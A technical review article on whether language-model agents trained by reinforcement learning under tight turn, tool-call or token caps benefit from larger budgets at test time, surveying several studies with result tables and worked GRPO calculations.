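# Do agents trained under tight step budgets make use of larger budgets at test time?

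## What does it mean to train with one budget and test with another?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by clicking through a website or running commands in a code repository, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers usually limit the length of each attempt during training, but evaluators and users often set a higher limit on the finished agent, hoping that longer attempts will succeed more often. The evidence for this is mixed, as trained agents differ in how much they gain from a higher limit, and some stop long before they need it.

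### The agent loop and its limits

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) gives a notation for web-browsing agents that also applies to other kinds of agents. At each step the agent receives an observation (a structured text version of the page and a screenshot) and picks one of six actions: click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop with an answer. The environment allows at most h steps. An attempt, or rollout, ends when the agent stops or reaches h, and h_stop is the number of steps it took. The reward is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

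A rollout can therefore end when the agent chooses to stop or when the limit cuts it off, which is called truncation. The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that end in truncation. Shen and colleagues set h = 30 for their tests on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, although most of those tasks need only about 6 steps. An agent that stops after 6 steps behaves the same under a limit of 30 as under 300, provided it has no information about which limit applies.

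Developers set limits in several units. A turn limit counts cycles of model output, action and observation. A tool-call limit counts uses of a tool such as a search engine. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed its web-search agents 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, and ended a run when either allowance ran out. The paper measures budgets in calls rather than tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) because calls determine how much outside information an agent can get, and because the number of tokens a multi-step task will take is hard to predict. A limit on generated tokens is more natural for reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and may take no actions.

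Context length, unlike a step budget, limits how much the model can attend to at once, including the text that tools return. A search agent that opens long web pages can therefore run out of context with most of its turns unused. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes search runs that end this way before the agent has produced an answer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that the literature often blurs the distinction between the number of steps a task requires, which is a property of the task, and context length, which is a property of the model.

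In work on coding agents, the limits on turns and context tend to rise together, since every extra turn adds text to the context. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software with at most 60 turns and a 64K context (65,536 tokens) per rollout, then evaluated it at 150 turns and 128K. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) also raised both limits, from 80 tool calls and 128K of context in training to 150 calls and 256K on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. When both limits change at once, a change in the score cannot be attributed to turns alone.

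### Why developers cap training runs

The reasons for a low cap come from how the training works. In group-relative reinforcement learning (GRPO), the model makes several rollouts of the same task and the algorithm compares them. Suppose 3 of 8 rollouts succeed. The average reward is 0.375, so each success scores 0.625 above the average and each failure 0.375 below it. The algorithm then makes the model's text in the successful rollouts more likely and its text in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Some versions also divide the differences by the spread of rewards in the group. If all 8 rollouts succeed or all 8 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In the plain GRPO run of Tang and colleagues, all rollouts failed in 50.9% of groups and all succeeded in 7.8%, which left 41.4% with mixed results to learn from.

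This procedure takes many rollouts. That same run used 8 per task and 46 tasks per model update, which makes 368 rollouts per update and 16,928 in all. The average rollout took 52 turns, for a total of roughly 880,000. If every rollout had lasted 150 turns, the total would have been about 2.5 million. An evaluation makes only one attempt per task. Tang and colleagues give this difference as their reason for using a short budget in training, which limits the computation spent collecting rollouts, and a long one in testing, which leaves the finished agent room to read, verify and submit. Shorter rollouts can reduce computation more than proportionally, because, as *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) notes, the computation needed for training can grow with the square of the sequence length.

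An average of 52 turns under a cap of 60 also suggests that the cap stopped many rollouts, though the average alone doesn't show how many.

Developers differ in how they treat rollouts that the cap cut off. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave a reward of zero to any rollout that reached the cap without an answer, the same as for a wrong answer. *SWE-MeM* (2026), on coding agents that manage their own memory, set a cap of 150 steps "to control training cost" and excluded failed rollouts over the limit from the update.

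Short rollouts also make it easier to tell which decisions helped. When the only reward comes at the end, a longer rollout reveals less about each decision. If an agent makes the right move at turn 3 and ruins the task at turn 40, training discourages both. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) studied this with a small model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and found that correct actions received credit in some rollouts and blame in others, depending on what came later. These contradictions cancelled out more than 80% of the learning signal. Shen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained web agents with a limit of 20 steps. Early in training, the agents came to associate going back or trying random links with success, and they learned much more slowly than agents with a limit of 5. However, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026),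 a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit, cautions that the variance of the updates also depends on the baseline and on the rollouts themselves, so no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere.

Long rollouts from early in training may also contain little worth learning. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, extra tool calls early in training mostly prolonged attempts that were failing anyway. Training therefore began with a smaller tool budget, which grew to 75 turns as the agent improved. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also raised the turn limit during training, doubling it in a second stage as the context length grew from 65K to 131K tokens.

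Agents can also be trained with a high cap. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports large gains from reinforcement learning of coding agents at 200 turns and 128K of context. The right cap seems to depend on the tasks. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate several simulated apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls.

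### How much a larger budget can add

Saying that an agent "exploits" a larger budget can mean that it takes more steps or that it succeeds more often. An agent that reruns the same failing test for ninety extra turns takes more steps without succeeding more often. Liu and colleagues call what an agent is allowed to use its "budget" and what it actually uses its "cost". When they raised the budget of a standard search agent from 30 to 100 calls per tool, its average number of searches rose from 13.77 to 14.24. Its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, though chance may account for part of this small difference.

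For one simple kind of agent there is an exact account of the gain. Assume that the agent receives no information about its limit, and that a truncated rollout always fails. Let N be the step at which the agent would stop if nothing interrupted it (infinite, if it would never stop). In the notation of Shen and colleagues, h_stop is then the smaller of N and h. Under a budget B, a rollout succeeds exactly when N is at most B and the final result is correct. Raising the budget to B′ leaves all those rollouts as they were and adds the ones that finish correctly in the new interval:

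success rate at B′ − success rate at B = P(correct and B < N ≤ B′) ≤ P(N > B)

The last term is the truncation rate at B. However large B′ is, the gain cannot exceed it.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, hits the step limit on 8, and solves 55 of the other 92. A higher limit doesn't help with the 37 it got wrong, because it had already stopped on its own. If it now finishes 5 of the 8 and gets 3 of them right, its score rises from 55 to 58, and no budget could raise it above 63. A difference this small is hard to detect by rerunning all 100 tasks at the new limit, because chance alone moves a score in this range by about 5 points either way. Resuming the 8 interrupted rollouts from where they stopped would be better.

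Zavidnyi and colleagues showed the bound's effect by running an untrained reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with different limits on generated tokens.

| Token limit | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 95.0% | 9.2% |
| 16K | 66.7% | 34.2% |
| 32K | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| 64K | 6.7% | 78.8% |

At 32K, a larger limit could have added at most 33.3 points. Doubling it let another 26.7% of rollouts finish and raised accuracy by 13.4 points, so about half of those rollouts were right. The same calculation for the step from 16K to 32K gives more than nine in ten. These ratios are rough, since the two columns need not come from the same rollouts. At 64K, more tokens can add little, whatever the model's remaining errors. The search agents of Liu and colleagues reached that point much earlier. On BrowseComp, a benchmark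 of facts that are hard to find on the web, only 0.8% of questions needed more than 50 calls, so a larger allowance could have added at most 0.8 points.

Many real agents break one of the two assumptions. Some can still score when they reach the limit. *AdaTurn* (2026) trains agents that inspect images to answer on their last permitted turn, even if they aren't ready. Zavidnyi and colleagues forced answers from an untrained model by ending its reasoning at 4K tokens and requiring an answer, which raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 56.2 points. The equation above no longer holds with forced answers, because some truncated rollouts were already correct, and extra time may even make them wrong. The bound on the size of the change still holds, because rollouts that stopped voluntarily are the same under either budget.

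When an agent knows its budget, changing the limit can affect even rollouts that end well before reaching it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents receive their total budget at the start and the remainder after every turn, so a different limit can change the first action. Some of Tang and colleagues' agents are a milder case. The software around the model reminds it to prepare its submission when 30 turns remain, which is after turn 30 under the training limit and after turn 120 under the evaluation limit (unless context runs short first). A rollout that would have ended at turn 45 in training may therefore go quite differently in the evaluation.

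### What a clean test requires

Testing the effect requires running the same checkpoint (one saved version of the model) at several budgets, which is less common than one might expect. The two-stage coding study evaluated its intermediate models at 65K of context and its final model at 131K, so its results don't separate the effect of further training from that of a larger test budget. Tang and colleagues evaluated all their models at 150 turns and 128K. Their GRPO model solved 47.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, while its base model solved 42.2%. This is good evidence that the training helped at the larger budget, but it doesn't show how much either score depended on having more than 60 turns.

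The test also needs several training caps, with everything else equal. A single model that stops at 20 turns may have learned to do so from a cap of 20 or from its training tasks, or it may have done so before training. Comparing it with the base model checks the last possibility. If the base model's accuracy keeps rising with the budget while the trained model's stays flat, the tasks evidently reward longer attempts and training has reduced the model's ability to benefit from them. If both stay flat, the tasks may simply be short. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) varied the turn limit for search agents in both training and evaluation, with up to 32 turns in each. Under the 32-turn limit, the agents averaged about 4 or 8 searches, depending on the training method, and according to the paper, 8 searches suffice for almost all questions of this type.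 A flat curve on such questions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the training cap.

Evaluators should report how many steps the agent takes as well as its accuracy. If accuracy stops rising as the budget grows, the agent may be stopping early or using the extra steps without benefit, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Evaluators should also report the truncation rate at each budget (the share of runs cut off by the step limit), because it caps the gain possible from a larger budget.

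Zavidnyi and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained three small models, each with two token caps and three random seeds, and compared all 18 runs with the base models at budgets far above the caps. They checked both the final version of each model and the version that scored best within the training budget, since choosing by score at the cap could favour versions that suit the cap. They recommend reporting accuracy and output length at several budgets as a general practice. Their models reason in text and do not act in an environment, which limits how far the results apply to agents.

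*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares base and trained models as multi-turn agents over a range of turn limits T. It reports Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K rollouts succeeds within T turns, mostly with K set to 8. A larger budget can add more to this measure than to ordinary accuracy. If 8% of rollouts hit the limit, independently of one another, a larger budget can add at most 8 points to ordinary accuracy. It can add up to about 49 points to Pass@(8,T), because about 49% of groups of 8 contain at least one rollout that hit the limit.

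## Do agents trained with few turns gain when they are given more?

The evidence from agents is mixed. Search agents trained with as few as 4 turns gained almost nothing from 32, but their questions rarely required long searches. Agents on harder tasks gained about 2 to 12 points when the limit rose, but they were trained with 50 turns or more, so these gains are weak evidence about agents trained with few turns. Mathematics agents trained with only 2 code calls fall somewhere between these two groups.

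### Search agents gained almost nothing

Zhao and colleagues ran the most complete experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Most of the questions require facts from several articles. They capped training at 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns, then tested every agent under all four caps on 4,125 questions, with four attempts per question. The score is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer exactly.

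They repeated this with four training methods. (They mention three algorithms in one sentence and four in the next, but their tables contain results for four.) Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. GiGPO also compares the actions that different rollouts took in similar situations. IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Tree-GRPO branches several rollouts from a shared beginning and compares the branches.

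| Method | Training cap | Score at the cap | Score at 32 turns | Searches at the cap | Searches at 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 4 | 49.49 | 49.49 | 1.72 | 1.73 |
| Search-R1 | 8 | 44.29 | 44.80 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| Search-R1 | 16 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| GiGPO | 4 | 47.23 | 47.26 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| GiGPO | 8 | 43.39 | 43.32 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| GiGPO | 16 | 44.96 | 44.93 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
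| IGPO | 4 | 49.12 | 48.89 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| IGPO | 8 | 45.18 | 45.18 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| IGPO | 16 | 42.21 | 42.37 | 2.96 | 2.95 |
| Tree-GRPO | 4 | 44.63 | 44.66 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Tree-GRPO | 8 | 44.74 | 44.97 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| Tree-GRPO | 16 | 42.69 | 42.60 | 1.69 | 1.73 |

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents gained almost nothing on average from a turn limit above their training cap. Across all 24 combinations of an agent and a higher limit, the change ranged from −0.40 to +0.51 points and averaged 0.03. Random variation in the sampled answers could produce differences of that size. Zhao and colleagues say that no method gained more than 0.3 points, but their tables show that the Search-R1 agent trained with 8 turns gained 0.49 points at 16 turns and 0.51 at 32.

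The agents' average number of searches also never rose by more than 0.11. The prompt did not state the limit, so a higher one gave them no reason to continue.

The paper's text gives averages of about 8 and 4 searches for agents trained and tested with 32 turns, but its detailed tables give 5.40 for Search-R1, 2.16 for IGPO, 1.41 for GiGPO and 2.54 for Tree-GRPO. If the tables are right, the agents stayed even further below the limit than the text suggests.

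Two agents seem to have learned to make a fixed number of searches. The IGPO agent trained with 4 turns averaged 3.00 searches under every limit, even when it had 32 turns. No agent in the study averaged more than 3.00 searches under a limit of 4, which suggests that the fourth turn went to the answer and that this agent used all its turns on practically every question at that limit. Training with only 4 turns may not be why it stopped at three searches, however, because the IGPO agent trained with 16 turns also averaged about three.

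The Search-R1 agent trained with 8 turns averaged 4.00 searches, and it kept to the search depth it learned in training whether the limit was raised or lowered. When the limit dropped to 4 turns, its score fell from 44.29 to 20.97, presumably because most rollouts ended just before the answer.

The IGPO and Search-R1 agents probably lost nothing by stopping where they did, because these questions need few searches. On MuSiQue, the question set with the lowest scores, the Search-R1 and GiGPO agents trained with 4 turns both scored about 0.9 points higher when given 32. This is at most weak evidence that extra turns help, since a difference that small could be due to chance.

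A token limit may also have mattered. The turn experiment kept the default limit of 4,096 tokens per response in both training and testing. If retrieved passages count towards this limit, a long search would have run out of tokens well before turn 32.

Agents trained and tested with 32 turns scored lower than agents trained and tested with 4, by 6.2 points for Search-R1, 4.9 for GiGPO, 4.2 for IGPO and 0.3 for Tree-GRPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable training on long rollouts. The Search-R1 agent trained with 32 turns did improve when given more turns at test time, from 22.12 at 4 turns to 39.11 at 8, 42.84 at 16 and 43.25 at 32. The agent trained with 4 turns scored above 49 at every limit but had a flat curve, so the slope alone does not show which agent is better.

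### Web agents trained with 5 steps stopped early

Shen and colleagues trained web agents under a tighter cap of 5 steps, as well as caps of 10 and 20. Most WebArena tasks take about 6 steps. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 750 tasks and tested it on 62 others with up to 30 steps allowed. Their training method, filtered behaviour cloning, trains the model to imitate only its successful rollouts, so under the cap of 5 the agent learned only from successes of at most 5 steps.

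This agent improved quickly at first and then got worse with further training. In the evaluation it often ended tasks prematurely, although it had 25 more steps than in training. The agent with a cap of 20 learned to take more steps. On a content management system, where tasks require exploration, the agents with higher caps did better, but on a Reddit-style forum the cap made little difference.

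The tight cap may have taught the agent to finish quickly, which would explain the early stopping, but the experiment cannot separate this from a shortage of data. Shen and colleagues point out that a cap of 5 yields fewer and shorter successful rollouts, so this agent had much less to learn from. They used the same settings for all three caps and note that a lower learning rate can reduce the decline. The test set is also small, with 62 tasks from five websites. Each website has about a dozen tasks, so a single task moves its score by roughly 8 points.

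The experiment also tested every agent with a single budget of 30 steps, so it doesn't show how much the 5-step agent gained from steps 6 to 30. An agent that often stops early can still gain on the tasks where it continues.

Shen and colleagues also trained agents on much larger sets of synthetic tasks, with fixed caps of 10 and 30 steps, and the agent with the longer cap did worse than the one with the shorter cap. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks mostly on live websites, the untrained model solved 55.8%, the agent trained with a cap of 10 solved 59.1%, and the agent trained with a cap of 30 solved 45.2%. On the full WebArena benchmark of 812 tasks, the figures were 18.3%, 23.8% and 19.0%.

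The two agents also changed in opposite ways during training. On 78 held-out tasks, the agent capped at 10 steps took fewer and fewer steps, and it went back or turned to a search engine less often. The agent capped at 30 quickly began to take more steps, but the added steps were mostly aimless. The shorter cap thus made the agent explore less than the untrained model but succeed more often. Shen and colleagues responded by raising the cap during training.

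### Mathematics agents gained more after training with larger caps

In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), even agents trained with very small budgets gained from larger ones at test time. The study used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to write and run Python code while solving math problems. The main experiment compared agents limited to 2, 4 or 8 code runs per problem in training, and tested them with limits from 1 to 16. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American math competitions, and each score is an average over 32 attempts.

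Accuracy rose with the test limit on all four problem sets and levelled off between 8 and 16 calls. Agents trained with higher limits gained the most. At a test limit of 16 calls, the agent trained with up to 8 calls beat the one trained with up to 2 by more than ten points on AIME and about seven on HMMT. At a test limit of one call, agents trained with many calls were sometimes slightly worse than the one trained with up to 2.

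One would expect this pattern if training with a small cap limited what an agent learned to do with extra calls but didn't entirely remove their benefit. A simpler explanation may be that agents trained with more calls become better at using code in general. The slight disadvantage these agents have at one call is evidence against that explanation, since better general coding ability should help there too.

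Other results in the paper are less clear. One table compares agents on seven sets of problems, and on some of these a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with 2 calls has a reported average of 29.6% with 2 calls and 29.1% with 4, but the seven scores behind the 29.6% actually average 28.3%, which would turn the small loss into a small gain. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained with 2 calls rose from 34.2% to 35.7%. Both agents wrote more code under the higher limit, so they used some of the extra budget, but it had little effect on accuracy.

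At the larger size, the agent trained with a cap of 2 calls also did nearly as well as one trained with a cap of 4 when the test limit was 4. Over five competitions, with 32 attempts per problem, they averaged 29% and 31% respectively. The large advantage of a higher training cap thus appears only with larger test limits.

The most extreme training cap in the paper is zero. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without running any code hardly used the 4 calls it was allowed in testing. It scored 0.14 on a measure of code use and averaged 22.7% accuracy, compared with 3.49 and 31.0% for a model trained and tested with 20 calls. The first model had never learned to use the tool that the extra budget provided, so the result is better evidence about missing skills than about stopping.

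*Agent RL Scaling Law* reports that in over 90% of correct answers that involved code, the agent ran it only once, even when more calls were available. If this held for the agents in the main experiment, correct answers with two or more calls would make up less than a tenth of all attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the gain of more than ten points on AIME that the agent trained with 8 calls seems to have made when the limit rose from 1 call to 16.

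The 90% figure may describe other agents or an earlier stage of training. Another possible explanation is the notice the software inserts after an agent's last allowed call, telling it that it can no longer use the tool. Under a limit of 1, every agent that runs code sees this notice after its first call, even if it would have answered next anyway. If the notice lowers accuracy, part of the gain from a higher limit comes from agents not seeing it, rather than from extra calls.

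### Agents trained with 50 turns or more gained clearly

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, used their CANOPY method to train Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. The cap was 50 turns and 32K tokens in training, and 100 turns and 61K tokens in testing. The two test sets are Test-Normal, which has 168 tasks, and Test-Challenge, which has 417, some of which involve apps that never appeared in training. Scores are the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four attempts.

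| Agent and test set | 50 turns, 32K tokens | 100 turns, 61K tokens | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, Test-Normal | 22.8 | 32.4 | 12% |
| CANOPY agent, Test-Normal | 79.5 | 83.2 | 18% |
| CANOPY agent, Test-Challenge | 54.6 | 66.1 | 25% |

The gains came mainly from the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar apps, because the agent already solved nearly all the easy tasks with 50 turns. Pu and colleagues estimate that the choice of samples alone gives a four-attempt average on Test-Normal a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a gain of 3.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

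Their results are especially useful because they include the untrained model at both budgets. The trained agent benefited from the larger budget at least as much as the untrained model when each gain is divided by the failure rate at the lower budget, as in the last column of the table. The untrained model gained more points on Test-Normal (9.6, against 3.7 for the trained agent), but it also had more room to improve, because it failed 77.2% of the tasks at the lower budget and the trained agent failed only 20.5%.

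Pu and colleagues also tried a version of the method on software repair, using a different model, Qwen3.5-9B. They capped training at 80 turns and 36K tokens. Raising both limits increased the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.9% to 50.2%. They do not say how far they raised the limits or how the untrained model did with the larger budget, so the 2.3-point gain is hard to interpret. It could be small because the budget increased only slightly or because more turns rarely help on this task.

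Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Turn Limits*, found a similar gain in web search. They first trained their agent, DeepMiner, a version of Qwen3-32B, to imitate about 3,000 successful rollouts by stronger models. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions, with a cap of 60 turns and 40K tokens, and tested it with up to 100 turns. On BrowseComp, accuracy rose steadily with the number of tool calls allowed. It passed 30.0%, the score of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, at around 60 calls and reached 33.5% at 100.

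The 40 calls beyond the training cap therefore added roughly 3.5 points, which is good evidence that the agent did not simply stop at its old limit. However, the agent may already have seen longer runs, because the rollouts it first imitated came from a procedure designed to avoid the usual restriction on turns. A filter removed excessively long examples, but some of the remaining ones may have exceeded 60 turns.

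Longer runs do not always reflect useful work. The model Mini-o3 (Lai et al., 2025) inspects images by repeatedly cropping and zooming. It was trained with "over-turn masking", which excludes from the update any rollout that exceeds the turn limit. According to *InSight-o3* (2025), this was meant to encourage interaction over many turns, and it made the model's reasoning markedly more adaptable.

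Mini-o3's training examples had a different effect on Qwen-3-VL, a model for text and images, in *PixelEyes* (2026). The model learned from them to crop the same or nested regions repeatedly until it ran out of turns, and its accuracy on VisualProbe-Hard, a test of visual search, fell from 34.91% to 24.52%. A different set of examples raised its accuracy to 50.94%. The comparison is between sets of examples and doesn't test Mini-o3 itself, but it is a clear case of an agent using its whole budget and doing worse.

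### How tight the caps were

The experiments with clear gains had loose caps on turns during training. Pu and colleagues set their cap at 50 because that covered the successful rollouts on hard tasks in a pilot run. The average rollout over all of training lasted 42.5 turns, close to the cap, but by the end the agent succeeded in 99.7% of its rollouts on the training tasks. If truncated rollouts count as failures, the cap was cutting off at most 0.3% of rollouts by then.

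The same limit was much tighter on the test tasks, which were harder. The gain can't exceed the truncation rate, so the 11.5-point gain on Test-Challenge means that at least 11.5% of rollouts hit a limit there, assuming nothing else raised the score. In training, the agent had learned on tasks it could nearly always finish in time, so a habit of rushing would have brought it little reward late in training. This experiment doesn't show whether an agent would gain as much if the cap had regularly interrupted it during training.

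DeepMiner's cap was probably loose as well. Its rollouts grew longer throughout reinforcement learning but stayed within the 40K-token limit. It is less certain how many reached the 60-turn limit, and some may have because BrowseComp questions are hard.

Most of the search agents of Zhao and colleagues did not use up their cap of 4 turns, so it was less tight than it sounds. GiGPO's agent averaged 1.62 searches and Search-R1's averaged 1.72. The exception was the IGPO agent, which made three searches, but it neither searched more nor scored higher with a larger budget. In the mathematics experiment, 2 calls may have been tight for some problems and ample for others.

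The 5-step web agent is therefore the clearest case of a cap below the usual length of the task, but it also has the least data and the fewest test budgets. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested tight token caps more thoroughly in reasoning models without tools, but the results for agents do not yet include an equally direct test.

### Context and temperature changed along with the turns

Tang, Xiang and colleagues measured how much running out of context holds back a search agent, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B without further training. It answered 9.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly with a context of 32K tokens, 23.7% with 64K and 30.3% with 128K. Under the 32K limit, search agents typically ran out of context after only 10 to 15 turns, because tool results are usually 5 to 10 times as long as the model's own text.

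The remedy was a sliding window. The software keeps at most the five most recent tool results. When it reaches five, it replaces the older ones with a short placeholder but leaves the model's own text in place. With this window, GPT-OSS-120B scored 33.3% with only 32K of context and came close to using all 100 turns.

DeepMiner used the same window in training and testing. With 32K of context, it scored close to 33%, almost its best result. The gain between 60 and 100 calls therefore needed little extra context, which makes it easier to attribute to the calls themselves.

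Pu and colleagues raised turns and tokens together, so their result does not separate the effects of the two. Their training figures suggest that the turns mattered more. The token limit ended only 0.18% of training rollouts, and the average rollout used 10,979 tokens over 42.5 turns, or about 260 tokens per turn. At that rate, 100 turns would take about 26,000 tokens, which is within the original 32K limit. But harder tasks, which gained the most, may use more tokens per turn.

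A third setting, the sampling temperature, also changed in this comparison. It was 0.9 in tests with the training budget and 0.6, the value recommended for the base model, in tests with the larger budget. A lower temperature makes a model more likely to pick its most probable next word, which can raise average accuracy without any extra turns. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from the lower temperature.

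The lower temperature probably does not account for most of the gain on Test-Challenge, where the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 67.7% to 82.5%. A lower temperature tends to make repeated attempts more alike, so it is unlikely to produce such a rise. A test with 100 turns at a temperature of 0.9 would settle the question.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this kind of confusion by changing only the number of turns. As a result, their agents might not have had enough tokens to use many more turns, which makes their flat curves hard to interpret. To isolate the effect of turns, an evaluator needs a large enough context at every turn limit and the same sampling settings throughout.

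### How much the tasks left to gain

The flat and rising curves come from different kinds of tasks. BrowseComp questions and the hardest AppWorld tasks often need dozens of steps, far more than the Wikipedia questions do.

Pu and colleagues tested the untrained model at both budgets, at least on Test-Normal. Zhao and colleagues did not test an untrained model at any of their four turn limits, so either the questions or the training could explain their flat curves. They compared trained and untrained Qwen3-8B only on the quality of individual searches.

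One clue from that comparison is that, for three of the four methods, the untrained model's search queries found more of the relevant articles than the trained agent's did. The untrained model wrote its queries from the same history as the agent, at each step of the agents' rollouts on 2,000 questions. GiGPO was the exception, as its trained agent found 49.58% of the relevant articles and the untrained model found 40.00%. The GiGPO agent also searched least.

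For IGPO, 40% of the articles the trained agent found were ones it had seen in earlier steps. A larger budget can therefore fail to help such an agent both because it stops early and because it would waste many of the extra turns if it took them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the difference in search depth comes from the reward. GiGPO gives more credit to actions near the end of a rollout, which favours short rollouts. IGPO rewards each search that brings the model closer to the answer, which favours long ones. The results for agents trained with 4 turns fit this account: GiGPO agents averaged 1.62 searches and IGPO agents averaged 3.00. All four methods had the same cap, so the cap cannot explain this difference.

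### How many training runs support each result

Testing one agent at two budgets can show whether that agent gains from the larger one, and this takes only one training run. Attributing the result to the training cap takes more runs, because agents trained with different caps also differ through randomness in training.

Chance differences between training runs can be large. Among the Search-R1 agents of Zhao and colleagues, the one trained with 16 turns scored 37.87 at its own cap, while those trained with 8 and 32 turns scored 44.29 and 43.25. Nothing about a cap of 16 explains why it should be worse than both, so it is likelier that one run went badly. A second run with the same cap might have scored several points higher.

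The same caution applies to the mathematics agents. Those trained with 8 calls scored seven to ten points higher than those trained with 2, a lead similar in size to the unexplained gap among the search agents. The lead appears on all four sets of problems, but the same trained agents produced all four results, so these are not independent repetitions. The agents were all compared after 500 training steps, so longer training can't explain the lead, but the variation between runs is unknown.

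Pu and colleagues trained one agent per configuration and say they lacked the compute for more runs. The main AppWorld run alone took about 2,690 GPU-hours. They tested that agent four times on each task, which measures the chance variation in testing and establishes its gain from the larger budget fairly well. But they can't estimate how much the gain would vary between agents trained in the same way, and because they used only one cap in training, they can't show how the gain depends on the cap.

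## Why would a training cap change what a model does without it?

A training cap limits which rollouts can earn a reward. Training changes the model's weights to make the rewarded text more likely, and those changes remain after the developer lifts the cap. If only short rollouts can succeed, training favours short rollouts, even on tasks where longer ones would have done better. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that their capped models beat their base models near the cap but fell far behind them at large budgets. To look for the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time.

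### How a cap can reverse the reward for length

Suppose a model makes eight rollouts of one task, the group size that Zavidnyi and colleagues used. Four are short, and two of those are correct. The other four are long, and the cap cuts them all off before they reach an answer, so they score 0. Without the cap, three of these four would have been correct.

Standard GRPO computes a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (the population version, which divides by 8 rather than 7). Training makes the rollout's text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

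| | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Standard deviation | √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 | √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484 |
| Advantage of a correct rollout | 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 | 0.375/0.484 = +0.77 |
| Advantage of any other rollout | −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 | −0.625/0.484 = −1.29 |
| Average over the four short rollouts | (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4 = +0.58 | (2 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29)/4 = −0.26 |
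| Average over the four long rollouts | −0.58 | (3 × 0.77 − 1.29)/4 = +0.26 |

The model wrote the same text with and without the cap, up to the point where the cap applied. With the cap, training makes the long rollouts less likely, including the three that would have reached a correct answer. Without it, training makes long rollouts more likely on average. The model has no information about the cap, so it cannot learn to be brief only when a cap applies. It becomes less likely to do whatever made the rollouts long, such as checking a result again or trying a second approach.

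The cap also prevents the model from learning from the problems where long reasoning would have earned the most reward. If only long attempts can solve a hard problem, all eight rollouts score 0 under the cap and the model learns nothing from them.

The cap puts less pressure on the model as the model adapts. In one run that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with a cap of 8K tokens, the same limit cut off 95.0% of the model's AIME answers before training and 33.3% after. With a 16K limit, the trained model finished every answer, so it had nothing to gain from a larger budget.

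### Changing one part of the training at a time

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8K-token cap on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, then repeated the run, changing one thing each time. They tested each model on the 60 AIME problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The differences in the table are in percentage points, and some are 0.1 away from what the rounded accuracies would give.

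| Training | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 64K | Difference from base at 8K | Difference from base at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 78.8% | | |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Truncated rollouts masked | 38.3% | 59.7% | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Overlength penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answers | 7.0% | 77.2% | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Changed length normalization | 48.4% | 55.6% | +39.3 | −23.1 |
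| Weak KL penalty | 47.1% | 56.2% | +37.9 | −22.5 |
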